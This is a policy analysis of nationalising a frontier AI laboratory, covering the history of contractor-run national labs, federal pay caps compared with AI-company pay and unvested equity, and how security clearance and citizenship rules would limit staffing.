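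Hundreds of employees retired around the handover, many to protect their university pensions. About 430 more accepted voluntary redundancy in the winter of 2007–08, and over 550 did so in 2012. That year a National Research Council panel reported that the relationship between NNSA and its laboratories had broken down badly enough to endanger their scientific work. Many staff blamed the profit motive, but the panel was more concerned about NNSA's detailed supervision, which a change of contractor could not fix.

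The higher fee also did not prevent accidents and lapses. In October 2006 police on a drugs call found secret documents in the home of a subcontractor's employee. In 2013 the director halted much of the work in the plutonium building over safety, and it took about three years to resume fully. In 2014 a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter, burst in an underground repository and closed it for almost three years. NNSA paid the company about $6 million that year out of a possible $63 million, and later decided to reopen the contract to competition.

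Triad National Security, which belongs to the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the nonprofit research organisation Battelle, has operated the laboratory since November 2018. In October 2024 the laboratory completed its first new pit certified for the nuclear stockpile, and in May 2026 ExchangeMonitor reported that a senator had congratulated the laboratory on its "great success". Construction has gone less well. According to NNSA documents cited by GAO, a plant for treating liquid radioactive waste may overrun because the contractor left some of the work out of its plans and built too slowly. The Department of Energy's *Office of Project Management Project Dashboard* (2026) rated that project red in August.

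This is not a clean comparison of nonprofit and for-profit management, because the university was part of all three operators, most employees stayed from one to the next, and NNSA supervised throughout the last two contracts. If anything, the history suggests that a government can change the owner without changing much else. It also shows that a change of employer can lead staff to leave even when their jobs stay the same.

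### Micromanagement and lost trust

Outside reviewers have given the Energy Department much the same advice for decades. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, complained that the department and Congress told the laboratories in ever greater detail how to do their work. It proposed handing the laboratories to a nonprofit corporation, with the government as a customer, but the department did not adopt the idea.

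In 2014 a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, judged that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had failed as an experiment in semi-independence. Congress had hoped to free the nuclear weapons programme from the Energy Department's bureaucracy, but had mostly added another layer to it. The panel found that officials checked individual transactions instead of judging results, and that the laboratories no longer felt like trusted partners. It wanted to put NNSA back under the Energy Secretary's direct control and replace most performance fees with fixed ones, but Congress kept the agency.

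A congressional commission on the effectiveness of the laboratories, led by Jared Cohon and TJ Glauthier, followed in 2015. It counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades, many with similar findings. It mainly advised the department to decide what the laboratories do and let them decide how. It found that the department had better relations with laboratories under its Office of Science, which pays for basic research, than with those under NNSA.

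The problem probably persists because an official who relaxes a rule will be held responsible if something goes missing, whereas nobody loses a job when an experiment takes four months instead of two. Supervisors of a laboratory that held the parameters of the country's most capable model would have even more reason to be cautious.

GAO, by contrast, put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities in 1990 because it thought oversight was too weak. Both criticisms can be right, because officials can demand a signature for every trip and still be unable to tell whether a $6 billion estimate is sound. More forms will not help them judge the estimate. That takes people who know as much about the work as the contractor does.

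The high-risk listing has narrowed. In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science for making progress, leaving NNSA and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. In 2013 GAO limited the listing to contracts and to projects costing $750 million or more. In its latest assessment, in February 2025, GAO found that NNSA met one of the five conditions for leaving the list, commitment by its leaders, and partly met the other four. NNSA has started its own reforms, but according to GAO it was not checking whether they made the high-risk areas better or worse.

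The Office of Science runs its laboratories under the same kind of contract as NNSA, and it jointly paid for the Exascale Computing Project. Its removal from the list shows that the contract can work. But its laboratories mostly do open research, and the state would presumably want a frontier AI laboratory to be secret, which would make it more like Los Alamos in that respect.

### Working against a rival

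The contractors' successes since the war have mostly come on long missions for a single customer, with no competitors. The Exascale Computing Project measured its programs against their own 2016 performance. Livermore reached ignition ten years after its deadline and was still first. A frontier AI laboratory competes with companies that release new models every few months, and users can compare the results the same day. If its leaders were unavailable for two or three months before each government review, they could miss a generation of models.

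Supporters of a state laboratory can reply that wartime Los Alamos was also in a race, or at least its staff believed so. Many of its scientists came because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. That fear made them accept isolation and long hours, and gave Groves priority for materials and the freedom to fund several approaches at once. A government that believed it was in a similar race over AI might well suspend many of the rules that slow its laboratories.

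But by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, so Los Alamos never had to keep pace with a real competitor. The work stayed urgent even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Los Alamos took 27 months to go from opening to test, and many of its leading scientists returned to their universities after the war. A frontier AI laboratory would have to keep up that pace indefinitely.

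The hydrogen bomb is a better precedent, because the Soviet Union was also working on one. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and Los Alamos, still run by the University of California, tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. So a contractor-operated laboratory has won a race in peacetime, although its three-year lead left far more room for delay than any AI laboratory has now.

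Some people at the time still thought Los Alamos was too slow. The physicist Edward Teller campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, and the government opened one at Livermore in 1952. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, but it then competed with Los Alamos for warhead designs for decades. A government could similarly set up two state AI laboratories, but it would have to divide the available researchers and chips between them or pay for twice as many.

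## Paying researchers under public pay rules

A state AI laboratory in the United States could pay its own employees at most about $250,000 a year, with a few exceptions, while Anthropic spends about five times that on its average employee. A contractor could pay more, but the national laboratories have made little use of that freedom.

### The ordinary pay scales

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) oversees civil service pay, and its *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) records a 1% rise for the year and local supplements of 17.06% to 46.34%. Salary and supplement together may not exceed $197,200, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for top officials. In the San Francisco area, which has the largest supplement, people in the top grade reach this ceiling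 after a few steps, after which outstanding researchers earn no more than good ones.

Agencies can put senior scientists on a separate scale that runs from $151,661 to $228,000, with no local supplement. The maximum is $209,600 in agencies without a certified appraisal system for these staff. The top of the scale is about 1.5 times the bottom, compared with a fiftyfold spread in jhallard's estimate. Raising the whole scale would therefore be an expensive way to attract the few people a laboratory most wants to hire.

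Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. But total annual pay is capped. For most employees the cap is $253,100, the rate for cabinet secretaries (level I of the Executive Schedule). For senior scientists in agencies with certified appraisal systems, it is $292,300, the Vice President's salary.

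Slow hiring is less of a problem than it was, because OPM lets agencies skip most of the usual ranking procedures for technical AI posts until 2028. Mahmood points out that this makes it easier to select candidates but does little to attract them.

### Critical position pay

The main exception is critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990. It lets an agency exceed the normal pay ceilings for a post that is critical to an important mission and needs extremely high expertise. The agency may exceed them only by as much as it needs to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person, and the whole government may have no more than 800 such posts at once. Agencies have hardly used the scheme. In 2025 OPM authorised 65 posts in 15 agencies, and only 25 people held one, according to *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), the OPM rule that revised the scheme in August 2026.

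Under the old rule, the pay limit was normally $228,000. An agency needed "exceptional circumstances" to go up to $253,100, and both "rare circumstances" and the President's written approval to go higher. OPM has abolished both tests. The default limit is now $253,100, and OPM's director can approve more after consulting the White House budget office. The new rule sets no maximum for these approvals, so in principle the director could approve $1 million for an AI researcher if the agency had the money and could show from market data that it needed to pay that much.

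The number of posts is therefore the tighter limit. OPM received one substantive comment on its proposal, a warning that easier approvals could use up the 800 posts sooner.

President Trump had already set aside half of these posts for work on securing critical minerals and other supplies. The White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, a memorandum of 29 May 2026, approves up to 400 posts for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who can help with this work. It allows pay of up to $400,000, the same as the President's salary, and does not mention AI researchers. According to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), no earlier administration had sought and obtained a president's approval for pay above level I. Northey (2026) writes in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure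 critical minerals* that attracting dealmakers from Wall Street "won't be easy" even at $400,000.

*Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), guidance to agencies from OPM's director, confirms that the 400 posts count towards the 800. If agencies fill all 400 and keep the 65 from 2025, 335 remain for every other purpose in government. For each post above level I, a laboratory would have to supply market data, evidence of its recruiting difficulties and the candidate's qualifications. The agency must review the extra pay every year and may reduce or end it, and an employee who has been notified of this cannot appeal.

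Other exceptions suit short-term appointments. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, or take on outside experts for up to 130 days a year while they keep their company jobs. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual rules and pay them more than comparable staff. Mahmood wants Congress to extend this authority to AI experts elsewhere in government, with up to 20 hires for each agency head or chief AI officer. Twenty people could greatly improve an agency's judgement about AI but would be too few to train a frontier model.

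### What frontier laboratories pay

Federal salaries are noticeably lower than those at leading AI companies, but not hopelessly so. In job advertisements and visa filings from 2025, base salaries for technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from roughly $200,000 to $700,000, so a senior federal scientist earns about as much as the lower-paid technical staff there. Most of the difference in total pay comes from company shares.

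OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The company had about 4,000 staff, and the awards equaled 46.2% of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). These figures come from data that OpenAI showed investors, and they exclude salaries and bonuses. Some researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars each in 2025, according to CTech, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

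Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee a month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The annual rate per employee, $1.28 million, is probably a slight underestimate because it uses the headcount at the end of September and the company had been growing fast.

These averages include salespeople and office staff as well as researchers, and a few huge packages raise them. Mahmood cites a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, which is probably closer to what a typical engineer would expect. At the top end, Meta reportedly offered one recruit as much as $1.5 billion.

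### Unvested shares in a takeover

The government can raise salaries year by year if Congress allows it. Employees' unvested shares are a harder problem, because the takeover could make them worthless.

Laboratories usually award shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Employees who leave early give up any shares that haven't vested. Anthropic uses both restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest, and options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. At that price, the options and units together were worth about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

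Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more. For a takeover, the more useful number is the 1.03 billion restricted stock units that employees had not yet worked long enough to receive. At $83 each, these units were worth $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Some of the options may also be unvested, so $16 million is a minimum.

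If the remaining units vest over about four years, an average employee who stays will receive roughly $4 million a year from them at the offer price. That is about three times the $1.28 million that Anthropic reports spending. Companies generally record share awards at their value on the grant date, and Anthropic's shares have risen a great deal since many of these grants. A government that matched only the reported cost would therefore offer most people a large pay cut.

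If the government took over Anthropic and cancelled the units, employees would lose their main financial reason to stay. Paying for all the units at once would also remove that reason. Private buyers often convert unvested awards into cash or shares in the buying company, which employees receive on the original schedule if they stay. A government agency has no shares to offer. It could promise cash, but employees would lose any future growth in value, which a rival company could still offer.

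The cash would also probably be subject to the annual federal pay limit of $253,100 or $292,300 unless Congress made an exception, because a payment that depends on continued government service looks very much like federal pay. An agency can defer amounts above the limit, but paying out $4 million a year that way would take a very long time.

Hiring from a company that stays private raises a different problem, because federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect companies in which they hold significant investments. An official in another field might keep the shares and stay out of AI decisions, but an AI researcher could not. Mahmood cites having to sell such shares as one reason experts hesitate to join the government. Unvested shares cannot be sold at all. US Tech Force, OPM's programme of short technology postings, avoids this problem by letting recruits take leave from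 their companies and keep their deferred pay. If a state laboratory did the same, many of its researchers would profit when its competitors did well.

### Paying through a contractor

At a contractor-operated laboratory, the relevant limit is the cap on how much of each person's pay the government will reimburse. The cap was $671,000 in 2025 and rises every year with an official index of employment costs, so it is probably a little under $700,000 in 2026. It covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some pension contributions.

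The contractor pays anything above the cap from its own money. The guaranteed fee at Sandia in 2014 was $25 million, which would provide only $25,000 each for 1,000 researchers, even if the contractor kept none of it.

The law lets the head of an agency make "narrowly targeted" exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs. An Energy Secretary could therefore approve reimbursement of a $2 million pay package without going back to Congress. The exception could cover a few dozen leading researchers, but it would be hard to call it narrow if it covered most of a laboratory.

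In practice, national laboratories pay far less than the cap allows. Their recent advertisements for experienced machine-learning scientists have mostly offered about $150,000 to $260,000. The Energy Department approves each laboratory's annual budget for pay rises, and managers have to consider how existing staff, such as physicists, will react to a new recruit's salary. Contractor status would remove the legal ceiling on an AI researcher's pay, but the laboratory would still have to depart from its usual pay practices.

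### The bill for 1,000 researchers

Consider a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff. The table compares their pay under several arrangements with Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million.

| Arrangement | Average pay | Annual bill | Annual gap with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule, everyone at the ceiling | $197,200 | $197 million | $1,086 million |
| Senior scientific scale, everyone at the ceiling | $228,000 | $228 million | $1,055 million |
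| The same, with 335 critical posts at $400,000 | $285,620 | $286 million | $997 million |
| Contractor, near the top of current laboratory salaries | $250,000 | $250 million | $1,033 million |
| Contractor, everyone at the 2025 cap | $671,000 | $671 million | $612 million |
| Anthropic's average cost | $1,283,040 | $1,283 million | None |

The comparison is rough. Anthropic's figure may include benefits that the federal salaries leave out, which would exaggerate the gap. But the comparison may also understate the gap, because researchers probably cost Anthropic more than its average employee, and few agencies could pay everyone the maximum salary.

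Using every spare critical position in the government closes only about 5% of the pay gap on the senior scientific scale. Moving researchers to a contractor at current laboratory salaries closes even less. Paying everyone the contractor cap closes about 40%, so a government that wants to compete on pay would gain much more from the contractor cap and its exceptions than from critical position pay.

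Buying out the unvested units would be a separate, one-off cost. At $16.1 million per person, it would come to $16.1 billion for 1,000 people, or about 15 years of the General Schedule gap. The cost would also depend on the date. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The same buyout would have cost $21.6 billion at the first price and $17.1 billion at the second.

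A government that could afford the computers could probably afford the salaries. An extra $1.1 billion a year for researchers would add only about 6% to what Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in early 2026. The difficulty is more political, because Congress would have to accept hundreds of people on a public payroll earning several times as much as the President. The Tennessee Valley Authority has already had trouble over the pay of one chief executive.

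### Two government AI bodies

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and has recruited well on modest pay. It has advertised research jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. About half of the maximum is a special allowance for technical talent, added to ordinary civil service pay. The maximum is worth roughly as much as the top of the US General Schedule.

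The institute began in November 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff within about two years. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, a kind of influence that a company cannot offer. The institute is too young to show whether researchers will stay for much of their careers.

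CAISI, the American counterpart, has had a harder time. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. It too attracted well-known people, including Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. But its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and the Commerce Department renamed it and changed its priorities that June. Its staff has remained small, probably a few dozen people. Mahmood says it still lacks adequate funding and a law establishing it, which leaves its work exposed to the next change of administration.

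Pay probably does not explain the difference, since American salary ceilings are at least as high as British ones. The British institute had several times the budget and steadier political support. A researcher might leave a company and accept a low salary for a few years, but would be less likely to do so for an office whose purpose might change after an election.

Neither body trains frontier models. The British institute's researchers can study systems from several companies, publish much of what they find, and return to industry with better reputations. A secret state laboratory would offer fewer of these opportunities. It would also need many more engineers to keep training runs going, and their work brings little public recognition.

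### Mission and money

People who already have tens of millions of dollars may not care much whether a job pays $228,000 or $1.3 million, and some have said so when explaining why they work in AI. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company also asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Very high pay also does not guarantee that a researcher will stay. Kabir mentions one whom Meta reportedly recruited for more than $1 billion and who left after a year.

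Rich people have also worked for the government almost unpaid before. During the Second World War, business executives ran much of American war production for a dollar a year. Most kept their company salaries, however, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman criticised the arrangement because the executives were making decisions that affected their own employers. A modern version would face the same objection.

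Anthropic's success also does not show that mission can replace pay, because the company selects people who care about its mission but still pays them extremely well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money first. Someone who believes in Anthropic's mission may also feel differently about a government department's.

Wealth makes it easier to take a government job, but also to stop working. On the day of the share sale, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would leave. Those who preferred public service could not immediately sell all their stock and join the government. Anthropic's employees could sell at most 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Until they sold the rest, conflict-of-interest rules could keep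 them from the work the government wanted them to do.

A sense of mission is most likely to attract senior people whose shares have vested and who have little left to prove in industry. There could be enough of them to staff a testing institute or fill the top posts in a larger laboratory. Engineers who joined a company in the past year or two have much less money and far more to lose by leaving. A state laboratory would probably find it easier to recruit a famous chief scientist than several hundred of these engineers.

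## Clearing staff: citizenship rules and security vetting

If a state laboratory classified all its work, its staff would need security clearances, which are government findings that a person may see secret information up to a stated level. Only US citizens could get clearances, whatever the laboratory paid, and they would generally wait several months. Non-citizens, who are probably a large part of the research staff at frontier laboratories, could work there only under a narrow exception.

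### The citizenship rule

President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) in August 1995, and it is still in force with amendments. It reserves clearances for US citizens who have passed a background investigation. The order says the government does not discriminate by national origin, so a researcher born in Beijing who has become a US citizen can apply. A permanent resident (green card holder) cannot, even after 20 years in the country. The order covers contractors' employees as well as civil servants, so hiring a company to run the laboratory would not avoid the rule.

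Most agencies use three clearance levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Energy Department has its own clearances, which also cover nuclear weapons data. ClearanceJobs (2018), a recruitment site for cleared workers, equates the Q clearance with Top Secret and the L clearance with Secret. The parameters of the country's best model would presumably be Top Secret, so most of the people working directly on them would need a Q clearance or its equivalent. They would also need a reason to see each secret, because a clearance does not entitle anyone to read everything at its level.

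Foreign ties can still count against a citizen. Under guidelines in use since 2017, a second nationality does not disqualify an American by itself, but hiding it may. Officials also ask whether a foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through relatives, property or business interests abroad. An applicant with parents in Shanghai has a much harder case to make than one with parents in Toronto. Under the order, officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

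Non-citizens can at most receive a limited access authorization, which is permission to see specified secrets without a clearance. The agency must have "compelling reasons" to grant it, the person must have special expertise, and the permission covers only particular projects. Investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years. The person may see nothing classified above the level that the United States could release to their own country. That last condition would exclude nearly all Chinese citizens, even those who have lived in California for the past decade. The Pentagon's rules for contractors are stricter and limit non-citizens to material classified no higher than Secret.

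The order lets agency heads make exceptions to these conditions to further "substantial national security interests", and it doesn't limit the number of exceptions. An Energy Secretary could in principle admit several hundred foreign researchers this way, but would have to defend each decision to a Congress that has been moving to restrict such access.

### Where frontier researchers come from

No frontier laboratory appears to publish the citizenship of its researchers. Most available counts cover people who were born or earned their first degree abroad, and many of them are now US citizens.

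The best recent figures on Chinese researchers come from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which tracked a sample of 675 leading researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a top AI conference, in 2019. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Of the 100 who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Some have probably become citizens since 2019, which would make them eligible for clearances.

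In a later edition of the dataset, covering 2022, people from China made up 38% of the top researchers working in the United States, Americans 37% and others 25%, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. The summary calls the first two groups Chinese-born and US-born, but the dataset again grouped researchers by the country of their first degree. An older Georgetown University study from 2019, which Hu reported on in the South China Morning Post, did use birthplace and found that 59% of computer scientists with doctorates employed in the United States were born abroad.

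Immigrants are also prominent among founders. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that 25 of 42 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. That figure is a poor guide to who could get a clearance, however, because immigrants can become citizens. Elon Musk, one of the founders, was born in South Africa, became an American citizen in 2002 and reportedly holds a Top Secret clearance. The first 11 researchers Meta announced for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China. Nearly all had doctorates from American universities, so a count by place of doctorate would have classed them as American.

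jhallard says only that a meaningful share of staff are on visas or have dual citizenship. The citizenship rule would exclude the visa holders but not the dual citizens who are American. Taken together, the evidence suggests that most top researchers at American laboratories were born abroad and that a smaller share, perhaps between a third and 60%, are not citizens. That range is a guess, and a government planning a takeover would need to ask the companies for the real number.

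### How long a clearance takes

Citizens can wait months for a clearance. In the spring of 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance for a Pentagon contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs. The paperwork took 20 days, the investigation took 97, and adjudication (officials deciding the case) took 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

The Energy Department's contractors seem to wait less time for clearances. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a government advisory committee on industrial security, include monthly averages of 153 and 187 days for Top Secret cases in 2025. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, so they are not directly comparable with the 243 days. The department's average for Top Secret cases in early 2018 was 385 days.

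Investigations for high-risk posts, which include those requiring Top Secret clearance, have become much faster. Across the government, the time taken for the fastest 90% of cases fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). But the whole vetting process still took 148 days early in 2026, compared with a target of 75.

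Part of the trouble is that faster investigations sent more cases to adjudicators. By March 2026 the Pentagon's vetting agency had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases awaiting decisions. Its stock of unfinished investigations has also begun to grow again. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows a rise from 98,000 in January to over 152,000 by the summer, while the council's main report shows a smaller rise, to 121,000.

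These numbers may all be unreliable. In December 2025 GAO found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and a third of it was off by more than 20%, according to the trade article *What DCSA Actually Does*.

A Pentagon official told the advisory committee that about 98% of clearance cases end favourably. AI researchers might do somewhat worse, because more of them have close relatives abroad and because recent drug use, including cannabis that is legal in California, also counts against an applicant.

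### Limits on foreign nationals at the national laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories have long employed foreigners on unclassified work. About 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to the American Institute of Physics. In fiscal 2025 the laboratories employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals and gave long-term research assignments to another 1,300, according to a letter from two senators published by the Office of Senator Lee (2026).

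Access has become harder since then. Congress decided to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories starting on 15 April 2025 (Ambrose 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). In December 2025 Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told its staff that the department had lengthened vetting for people from a wider list of countries that also included Cuba, Syria and Belarus. The same month The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new defence bill contained further limits on entry by nationals of the original four countries.

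The current rules are in the Department of Energy's order of 31 March, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026). It bars citizens of the four countries from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and the weapons factories unless the Energy Secretary or the head of NNSA grants a waiver and certifies to Congress that admitting the person serves national security. The order makes no exception for permanent residents, although PolicyRisk's summary of the statute lists one. At the other laboratories, people from countries the department considers sensitive need approval before they start. The department does not publish its list of sensitive countries, but the list has reportedly long included India and Israel.

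Berkeley Lab (2026), which does no weapons work, tells managers to allow 60 days for these approvals. It offers no fast track, and the wait also applies to remote employees and on-site job interviews. Green-card holders and people who have moved to a third country count as foreign nationals. A Canadian citizen born in China, for example, goes through the stricter process. The lab repeats the reviews every two years, and an employee who fails one loses the job.

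| Researcher | Security clearance | Unclassified work at a laboratory such as Berkeley | Unclassified work at a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including naturalized and dual citizens | Eligible, but officials weigh foreign ties | No foreign-national review | No foreign-national review |
| British visa holder or permanent resident | Limited access only | Can start once the laboratory files a request | Needs checks first in restricted areas |
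| Indian visa holder or permanent resident | Limited access only | Needs approval first, about 60 days | Needs approval first |
| Chinese permanent resident | Limited access, very unlikely | Needs approval first, about 60 days | Barred by the department's order, apparently not by the statute |
| Chinese visa holder | Limited access, very unlikely | Needs approval first, about 60 days | Barred without a waiver |

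The rules may tighten further. In August, the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) described a bill that would bar nationals of the four countries and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, again with waivers, and revoke any access they already have. If it passed, a state AI laboratory at Berkeley would face much the same restriction as one at Los Alamos.

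### A worked example with 1,000 researchers

Suppose the government wants to move 1,000 researchers from a private company into an Energy Department laboratory. The following assumptions are rough, but they are consistent with the figures above:

- Half of the researchers are US citizens. Of the 500 who are not, 300 come from countries on the sensitive list, including 150 from China.
- 5% of the citizens (25 people) already hold a suitable clearance. The other 475 apply on the first day.
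- 40% of these applicants have a clearance after six months and 85% after a year.
- 80% of them could receive interim access within about a month, while the investigation continues.
- For unclassified work, the laboratory files requests for the other 200 foreigners before the first day. The department rejects 10% of the people from sensitive countries.
- No non-citizen receives limited access to classified work.

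| Arrangement | Working on the first day | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work classified, full clearance required | 25 | 215 | 429 |
| All work classified, with interim access | 25 | 405 | 429 |
| Only 200 posts classified, ordinary national laboratory | 700 | 970 | 970 |
| Only 200 posts classified, weapons laboratory | 700 | 835 | 835 |

In the first arrangement, for example, 40% of 475 is 190, and adding the 25 people who already had clearances makes 215. In the last two, citizens waiting for a clearance do unclassified work. Cleared people would fill only 95 of the 200 classified posts after six months, and 174 after a year.

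The result depends much more on citizenship than on processing times. If 700 of the 1,000 were citizens, the fully classified laboratory would have 600 people at work after a year instead of 429. If the government doubled the speed of vetting, it would fill posts sooner but could never employ more people than there are citizens among the 1,000.

The Energy Department could probably handle 475 more applications. Its contractors received about 9,300 initial Top Secret decisions in 2025, so the increase would be about 5%. Moving all of Anthropic's staff would be harder. If half of its 5,300 employees were citizens, the increase would be nearly 30%.

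### Émigrés and spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project could not have followed a citizens-only rule. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, was an Italian citizen. The United States classed him as an enemy alien until October 1942, seven weeks before the reactor started, and he became a US citizen in 1944. Emilio Segrè, whose group made the measurements that ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb, was also an Italian citizen when he arrived at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the theoretical division, had been a US citizen for only two years when the laboratory opened.

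Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos under an agreement of August 1943, and several were refugees. Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist who had helped explain nuclear fission, became a British subject within days so that he could go. Joseph Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and the Americans let him in anyway.

Security officers often objected, and General Groves often overruled them. He ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer in July 1943 despite the director's past links with communists. But he tried to intern Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and the Secretary of War refused.

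Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy on the British team, shows the harm this openness could do. He was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and became a British subject the next year. He was already spying when he crossed the Atlantic. British security officials had a report of his communism but judged the risk acceptable, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurances instead of investigating him themselves. In June 1945, about a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the implosion bomb. He confessed in January 1950. Historians often estimate that he and other spies sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

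A citizens-only rule would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall, a young physicist born in New York who, like Fuchs, gave away the implosion design, or David Greenglass, an American soldier in the workshops. It would also have excluded Fermi, Segrè and Frisch. For the bomb, admitting the foreigners was almost certainly right, because the Americans finished first and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949.

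The case for hiring foreign researchers is weaker for AI than it was for the Manhattan Project. A leak that saved a rival even one year would wipe out a seven-month lead. The Manhattan Project's émigrés had mostly fled the governments the project was meant to defeat, whereas many Chinese researchers have ordinary family ties to China and go back to visit. But China trains many excellent AI researchers, and excluding its citizens from an American laboratory would send some of them home to work for its competitors.

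### Ways to employ non-citizens

The simplest way to keep foreign researchers is to classify less. The government could keep experiments on small models unclassified and restrict only the parameters of the best models and a few methods for training them. Researchers could send questions to a secret model and study its answers without being able to copy the model. In the worked example, classifying less more than doubled the number of people at work after a year.

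Deciding which methods to classify is difficult. A better training method usually starts as a small experiment, and a rival would value it at least as much as a model that will be out of date in six months. If the government leaves the method unclassified, anyone who quits can take it with them, but if it classifies the method once the experiment works, a foreign researcher could lose access to their own discovery. Theft is a real risk. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI computing systems.

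A split laboratory would also be awkward to manage. Under the Energy Department's order, a person from a sensitive country may not directly supervise a contractor's employee who has a clearance, unless a senior official grants a waiver. A Chinese or Indian researcher who leads a team at a private company might therefore have to give up the members who have clearances. Chinese staff may also be quick to notice when an employer distrusts them. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat.

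Interim access would help only citizens. The 1995 order allows it in exceptional circumstances, for identified categories of information, while an accelerated investigation continues. Agencies already make a similar preliminary decision to let people start work, though not necessarily to let them see secrets. For high-risk posts, this decision took 24 days on average in the spring of 2026, and about 80% of new workers start on the basis of one. Since nearly all applicants eventually pass, the government would seldom have to withdraw interim access. The risk is that a spy could have access to the model for several months before investigators finished.

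Another approach is to make foreign researchers citizens. This usually takes five years after getting a green card, and Indians can wait more than a decade for the card itself. The law already offers a faster route to people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security, but only five a year can use it. Congress could raise that limit to 500. In 2008 the Pentagon began offering quick citizenship to immigrants with scarce medical or language skills who joined the military. It recruited more than 10,000 people before it stopped taking new ones in 2016 over worries about vetting. Chinese and Indian researchers who became Americans would have to give up their original nationality, because neither country allows dual nationality. New citizens would still need a clearance, and their relatives would still live abroad.

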